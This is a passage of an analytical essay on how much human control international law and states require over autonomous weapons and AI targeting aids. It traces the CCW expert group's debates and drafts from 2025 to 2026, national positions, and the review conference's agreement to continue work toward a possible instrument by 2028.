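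The operator's trust must also be calibrated, by which Puscas means that how far a person trusts a system should match what it can actually do. Dismissing a good warning is as much a failure of calibration as accepting a poor one, and may be the more dangerous error on a ship under missile attack.

Even with a perfectly calibrated score, operators can't tell which of the targets marked "90%" are wrong. If they see only the score and a box around the target, they can reject everything below a certain number, but software could do that without them. To catch a mistake the software missed, they need more time to look at the picture or information the software didn't use, which they might get by calling a unit that watched the target the day before.

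### Has air defence practice lowered the standard?

The political scientist Ingvild Bode argues in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025) that crews like those on the Patriots have shaped what states regard as enough human control. Bode draws on research with Tom Watts into air defence systems, which at least 89 states operate. Since the 1960s, designers have automated more and more of the work because missiles fly too fast for people. The remaining operators have less to do, understand less of what the system does, and may have only seconds to authorise or stop a shot. In Bode's view, this level of control became the accepted standard because states kept building and using such systems, without anyone deciding that it was acceptable, and it now makes similar arrangements look normal for loitering munitions and AI tools.

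*Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* (Bode and Huelss, 2021) describes how diplomats in Geneva try to write a norm of human control while engineers and soldiers create another through their everyday work, mostly without discussing it. The norm created in practice may make the negotiated one harder to establish, because states don't like to adopt a rule that their own weapons already break.

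Some of the evidence supports this well. The Pentagon said for years that systems such as Patriot had to be under "positive human control". Hawley found that nobody had defined the phrase, and that officials considered the requirement met even if it meant little more than having an operator present. After the Iran Air disaster, the investigators recommended no disciplinary action. States have also used air defence as a precedent. The United States argued in Geneva that a user need not know the specific target when activating a weapon, and its examples included guns that shoot down rockets.

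The evidence for a decline is weaker. The air defence research that Bode draws on rests on five failures: the two Patriot shootings and the loss of three airliners, over the Gulf in 1988, Ukraine in 2014 and Tehran in 2020. Studying accidents can show how control fails, but not how well it usually works or whether it has got worse. The role of automation also differed greatly between these cases. The automated data were right on the USS Vincennes, which shot down the airliner over the Gulf. In Tehran, according to Iranian investigators, the crew had moved their launcher without realigning its radar, so the airliner appeared to come from the wrong direction.

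Human control can also only have declined if it was once better. In July 1943, American gunners on and around Sicily, aiming by hand, shot down 23 of their own transport aircraft, many of them full of paratroopers. Those gunners had far more direct control than a Patriot crew, but it didn't help them identify their targets.

States have sometimes responded to failure by demanding more control. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the US Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence, and still had to approve their shots when Hawley wrote in 2017. The Defense Science Board asked for more operator involvement, and the army began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But the army lengthened their training only slightly, and Hawley thought it was still inadequate for such a complex job.

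Bode therefore argues persuasively that operators now do less and that states have tolerated this in air defence. It is less clear that states have accepted the same standard for other weapons. A government may accept a few seconds of supervision for a gun that shoots at missiles but object to it for a drone that targets people. The test is whether states keep citing air defence to justify equally brief supervision of such drones. Bode's work also adds to the case against basing an account of human control on current practice, as Horowitz and Scharre did, because practice can change without anyone deciding that it should.

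### When a person approves each target

Many armies now use AI to suggest targets for a person to approve. These aids aren't autonomous weapons, since they need that approval, but Bode argues that they can weaken control in a similar way. They tend to speed up decisions, and a person who receives a steady flow of suggestions may come to prefer acting on them to doing nothing.

Public evidence on how long people spend on each approval is thin and comes mostly from journalists. In Manson's report for Bloomberg, an American operator said that he could sign off as many as 80 targets in an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That reduces the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. These figures don't show whether he made more mistakes, because the software may have removed tedious work and left him the same time to think.

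In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, although they understood the system to be wrong in roughly one case in ten. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders can't check their figures. But if their description is accurate, spending longer on the same check would not have caught men wrongly marked as militants, because confirming that a target is male doesn't show whether he is a militant.

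A minimum review time would be a poor safeguard by itself. Ten seconds may be enough to assess a tank in an open field that a drone has watched all morning, but an officer given only a name and a score by the software could learn nothing more by waiting an hour. He would need the evidence behind the software's suggestion, a source it hadn't already used, and superiors who accept that he will sometimes say no.

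Armies could measure how often an officer who must approve suggested targets catches the wrong ones. Airport security services insert false images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage and record how many the screeners notice. Armies could do the same in exercises by mixing known mistakes into the suggested targets. If an officer approves 40 out of 100 wrong targets, the review removes 60% of that kind of error, and a commander can plan on that basis. The test would cover only the mistakes its designers thought to include, and an officer who knows it is an exercise may look more carefully than in the fourteenth hour of a real shift.

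## How much control do states say is needed?

In May 2025 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the CCW expert group, asked delegations whether IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets. He also asked whether, if it doesn't, people can exercise judgement and control indirectly, for example before the weapon starts searching for a target. The answer determines whether a commander may release the drone in the valley for an hour without anyone watching it.

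### Is direct control always necessary?

Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said no, according to Varella. Germany expected people to exercise most of their control before the weapon selects a target. France wanted control during development and programming, and then through rules of engagement and mission parameters limited in time, space and objective. France also said that the operator must be able to monitor the weapon's reliability during use, and that some situations would call for more direct control, such as deactivating the weapon where feasible. By Germany's standard, the commander might have done enough once she had marked the valley and set the hour. By France's, she would also need some way of knowing that the drone was still working properly, which is hard under jamming.

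The ICRC didn't ask for constant physical control either. It asked for control over effects, secured by a combination of prohibitions and restrictions.

Austria said that control is always needed, in both the development and the engagement phases. But it was not asking for someone to steer every weapon, because it also argued that people can exercise indirect control during an attack. It said that indirect control differs from direct control in quality, not only in timing. It isn't clear whether Austria would accept a boundary that is set before launch and still constrains the drone when it attacks. South Africa came closer to demanding direct control when it called for human oversight throughout targeting.

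Human Rights Watch objected to the question because nobody had defined "direct" and "indirect" control. The value of a kill switch, which looks like direct control, depends on how long the operator has to use it.

Ireland listed circumstances that should affect how much control is needed, including how many civilians are present, how hard the targets are to distinguish and how predictably the weapon behaves. A weapon on the open sea might need less direct control than one in a city. Human Rights Watch agreed that surroundings matter but wanted the level of control available to determine where an army may use the weapon. The two approaches should give the same result if applied strictly, but a commander who is told that control depends on context may argue that jamming is part of the context, so less control is needed. That argument is harder to make under Human Rights Watch's approach.

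### Requirement or means of compliance?

The delegations also disagreed about whether the law requires human control or whether control is just one way to obey rules about something else. The positions below are from the May 2025 meeting.

| Participant | Is human control a legal requirement in itself? | What it wanted from the talks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | No, control is one measure among several for complying with IHL | A detailed statement of existing rules and of measures to implement them |
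| Russia | No, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" has no general relation to international law | Freedom for each state to choose its forms and methods of control |
| United Kingdom | No, but people can't ensure compliance without it | Judgement and control that take account of the context |
| Australia | No, it is a means of complying | Specific control measures, with the disputed term kept as a compromise |
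| Austria | It is close to existing rules, and states may develop the law further | Control in every phase, preferably with the word "meaningful" |

If human control is a legal requirement, a state breaks the law by using a weapon without it, even when every strike hits a lawful target. If control is only a means of complying with the law, the state may comply in some other way. Suppose an army says its software recognises enemy vehicles so well that the weapon needs no boundary, time limit or supervisor. A critic could point to the missing limits if the law required control, but would otherwise have to show that the user had broken the rules on distinction, proportionality or precautions.

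This may not be very difficult in most cases. Those three duties fall on people, and a commander can hardly assess the danger to civilians from a weapon that might strike anywhere at any time. This is roughly the British argument, and it brings the two sides closer than they appear from their statements. The dispute matters more when an army has good evidence that its weapon works and doesn't want to be told how to supervise it.

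Austria cited Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which obliges attackers to call off an attack in some circumstances, as evidence that control already has a place in this area of law. The United States replied that no treaty or customary rule of human control had developed from it. Britain and Australia agreed, and they seem right on that point. But Austria also argued that new technology can justify new rules, as it did when states banned cluster munitions. That argument doesn't depend on what the law already requires. The NGO Article 36 reminded the meeting that the CCW exists to make law, so the lack of an existing rule shouldn't stop states from writing one.

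South Korea shared the American worry that states interpret the term differently, and suggested a footnote or a one-page explanation. Austria offered an annex of good practices. Brazil thought it was the delegates' job to sort out such differences.

### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no single level suits every weapon and every use. The phrase doesn't require anyone to approve each target.

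The directive also sets firmer rules. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. Supervised systems that protect bases and crewed ships from sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review, so the ship's gun probably wouldn't need either approval, while the valley drone probably would need both. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

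These rules are fairly demanding as written, but the department wrote them for itself and can change them, so other states can't rely on them as they could on a treaty.

The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) puts Britain close to the United States because both prefer a standard that varies with context over a fixed threshold and consider existing law adequate. Germany, by contrast, holds that IHL requires meaningful human control. But it also told the expert group that people would exercise most of that control before the weapon selects a target. A government can therefore believe that the law requires human control but not that someone must watch the attack.

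### The drafts of December 2025 and July 2026

In den Bosch gave the group a draft in 2024 and kept revising it as states commented. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states supported negotiating on that basis, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

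The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December, would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances. This test concerns control over effects, so a commander could meet it without anyone operating the weapon directly.

The draft also declared context-appropriate human judgement and control "needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with the law. It then listed measures that states "should" take:

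- A person assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- Those responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
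- The weapon operates only inside a defined perimeter and only against "military objects".

The next July, the chair circulated a draft of the group's final report. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that this draft kept the ban on weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit. It also added a provision, missing from the December version, on the predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability of the weapon's operation. In December states had been asked to make sure that people understood the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. That is a weaker demand, because a weapon can be unpredictable even if people understand its limitations.

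The restriction on targets in the December draft was later removed. The ICRC describes it as a limit to military objectives by nature, though the draft used the looser phrase "military objects". The ICRC wanted the restriction restored, and gave the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while but has returned to its ordinary route by the time the weapon strikes.

Such a limit would have removed one important source of error by ruling out the drone in the valley, since the truck is military only through its use. It would not have ruled out the weapon in the industrial district, which failed to distinguish army lorries from civilian ones, because army lorries are plausibly military by nature.

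The ICRC's other main complaint was that the draft didn't prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It struggled to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It still called the draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### September 2026: who has to decide, and when?

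The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September. Delegates had to agree which weapons they were discussing before they could settle how much control an autonomous weapon needs. Whether a weapon was included depended on how much of the targeting a person had done.

The chair's text excluded a weapon from its definition if the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined the specific target or group of targets. Norway gave the examples of an enemy vehicle with a particular licence plate and a convoy of tanks "moving down that road". A weapon sent after either would be excluded, but one sent after enemy vehicles in general would not. On the final day, according to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch recorded the same understanding. If people supply only a category and the system determines which objects in it to engage, the system counts as autonomous.

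Some states wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined the moment or circumstances of the engagement. Singapore objected that nobody can do this, because the weather may change or the enemy may act. Its delegate said that a state can determine "only the intended or expected circumstances", according to the United Nations' transcript of the meeting on 1 September, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). South Korea supported Singapore's proposal to refer to anticipated circumstances instead.

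A longer argument concerned the phrase "human judgement and control". The chair proposed changing it to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because it thought the old order suggested ongoing human control over the weapon while it operates. Britain also supported it, arguing that human mechanisms are only part of the controls that compliance may require. Norway called the reversal a major concession. Pakistan warned that if only the judgement was described as human, someone might conclude that a machine could control itself. Pakistan's objection is close to Britain's reason for supporting the change, since a software lock that keeps a drone out of a village is a control that operates without a person.

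The chair tried to reassure both camps with a second sentence. Under it, human beings would exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined, based on the attack's anticipated effects, that the use would comply with IHL. The UN transcript of that debate shows delegations objecting to this sentence for opposite reasons.

Israel thought the paragraph demanded too much, because it might require a person to determine for each use whether the attack would be lawful. Israel wanted the text to concentrate on the lawful outcome, not on how anyone reached it. Norway found the paragraph too weak, because a determination before activation might then always be enough. It pointed out that the duty of constant care can require people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Pakistan added that the determination could become a substitute for control. A commander who concluded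 in good faith that the attack would be lawful could satisfy the paragraph, even if she had little ability to constrain what the weapon then did.

Suppose the mortar team sells its truck to a farmer twenty minutes after the commander releases the drone, and a scout radios her the news. Under the chair's sentence, she could argue that her original determination was reasonable and so satisfied the paragraph, although Article 57 would still oblige her to call off the attack if she could. Norway wanted people to remain able to act on their judgements, including when changing circumstances require a reassessment, which would have made it a problem to release a drone that nobody could recall.

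Singapore objected that similar wording from Ireland seemed to demand constant human control, which it said contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway said it did not mean constant control, but that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. This is a good answer for the ship's gun, because nobody has a new judgement to make when a missile is two seconds away. It is less complete for a drone whose link has been jammed for half an hour. Norway's wording could cover that case if "capacity" includes a fail-safe, such as one that makes the drone return when the link fails, but the delegates would have had to specify this.

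Pakistan thought the camps were closer than they looked. The United States had itself proposed that people carry out their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before a weapon is used. In Pakistan's view, the remaining difference was between acting with care and having the capacity to control the weapon. A diligent commander may still have no means of stopping it.

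### A list of duties or a list of examples?

The measures caused a similar split. The ICRC insisted that all of them apply to every autonomous weapon, though the details vary from case to case. It noted that they contained no fixed figures and already reflected what armed forces do. Israel wanted states to use the measures "where appropriate", as practical tools for obeying existing law, and Canada denied that they were existing or cumulative obligations. Norway praised the chair's introductory wording as "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. This may have been the only wording everyone could accept, but it also allows an army to skip half the measures and still claim to be applying the paragraph.

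By then the chair's proposal also no longer included a limit on the number of engagements, on the theory that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covered it. The ICRC, Norway and Nigeria asked for the limit to be restored. Norway argued that requiring fresh authorisation after a certain number of strikes is a very practical way to keep the weapon in line with what the commander intended.

Another reason to cap strikes is that a cap limits the damage even when nobody knows the weapon's error rate. The weapon that made all its mistakes in snow averaged six wrongful strikes per search on a snowy day. If it had to stop after one strike, it could make at most one wrongful strike per search, even if nobody had tested it in snow. An army that released six such weapons would lose most of this benefit, so the cap works only if somebody also limits the number of releases.

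### What states adopted on 4 September

The chair circulated another draft on 3 September, according to the document list of the UN disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). The group adopted its report by consensus the next day, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) confirms the date.

In den Bosch presented the result to a preparatory meeting the following week. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that meeting, he said that the agreed elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict. The elements list relevant measures and specify how people exercise this control and judgement. They also include steps to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and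 its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

In den Bosch's summary suggests which compromises states made. It puts "control" before "human judgment", as Israel and Britain had wanted. Its reference to law applicable in armed conflict resembles an American proposal and replaces the broader reference to international law that Pakistan and Bangladesh had defended. The requirement that people understand the weapon's effects is closer to the December draft than to the July draft's provision on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. He didn't mention those four properties, but the speech was short, so the omission is weak evidence that states deleted them. The rule on anticipating and limiting effects, paragraph 32 of the July draft, appears to have survived in some form, because on the last afternoon Türkiye still named paragraph 32 among the provisions worded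 as "must".

A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye stated how it understood the text. It said the references to control and human judgement don't establish legal standards beyond existing IHL or require "constant direct human control" over a weapon in every phase of its use. It accepted the provisions worded as "must" only as statements of obligations each state already has, which matters because Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I. It also understood one paragraph as allowing a weapon to act autonomously within mission parameters that a person had authorised earlier.

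The point about constant direct control was hardly controversial by then. Norway had wanted to keep a sentence in the draft report that made the same point, and the ICRC agreed that IHL doesn't necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself. Türkiye's claim that the text creates no new standard matters more, because it supports the US position in the dispute of May 2025. No delegation responded to it before the chair suspended the meeting. That doesn't mean they agreed, and Türkiye's reading doesn't bind them. But its objection is now on the record if a state later says the report requires a certain kind of control.

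Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. It still considered the common understanding considerable and wanted treaty negotiations to be based on it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly found that the report doesn't fully reflect the group's progress but provides a sufficient foundation for a new treaty. Russia also welcomed the report, but repeated that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of control. Austria and Russia could both be pleased with the text partly because it left open whether any of it would ever bind them.

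### Two more years

The report recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed that the conference launch negotiations. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

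ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the conference ended on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but without a commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement, but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively.

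The most detailed account of the last night is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Magnus Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. According to Løvold, the proposal began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol and became, during Friday night, a mandate for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". By about two in the morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were gone by half past three. The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status is undecided.

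The outcome could in theory still be a binding protocol, since those words don't exclude one, or it could be a declaration that repeats existing law. The choice affects the argument about control, because a declaration could describe good practice without settling whether a state that ignores it has broken the law.

Parties to the convention decide by consensus, so any of them can veto a proposal. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and it passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023 and 166 to 3 a year later. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports similar support for another. These resolutions are non-binding and cautious. In resolution 80/57, the Assembly reaffirmed that states must not use weapons that cannot comply with IHL, a rule that even opponents of a treaty accept.

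Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW, as governments did with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A separate treaty would let these states restore the limits that disappeared from the drafts and add the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. Russia and the United States couldn't block such a treaty, but they wouldn't have to join it.
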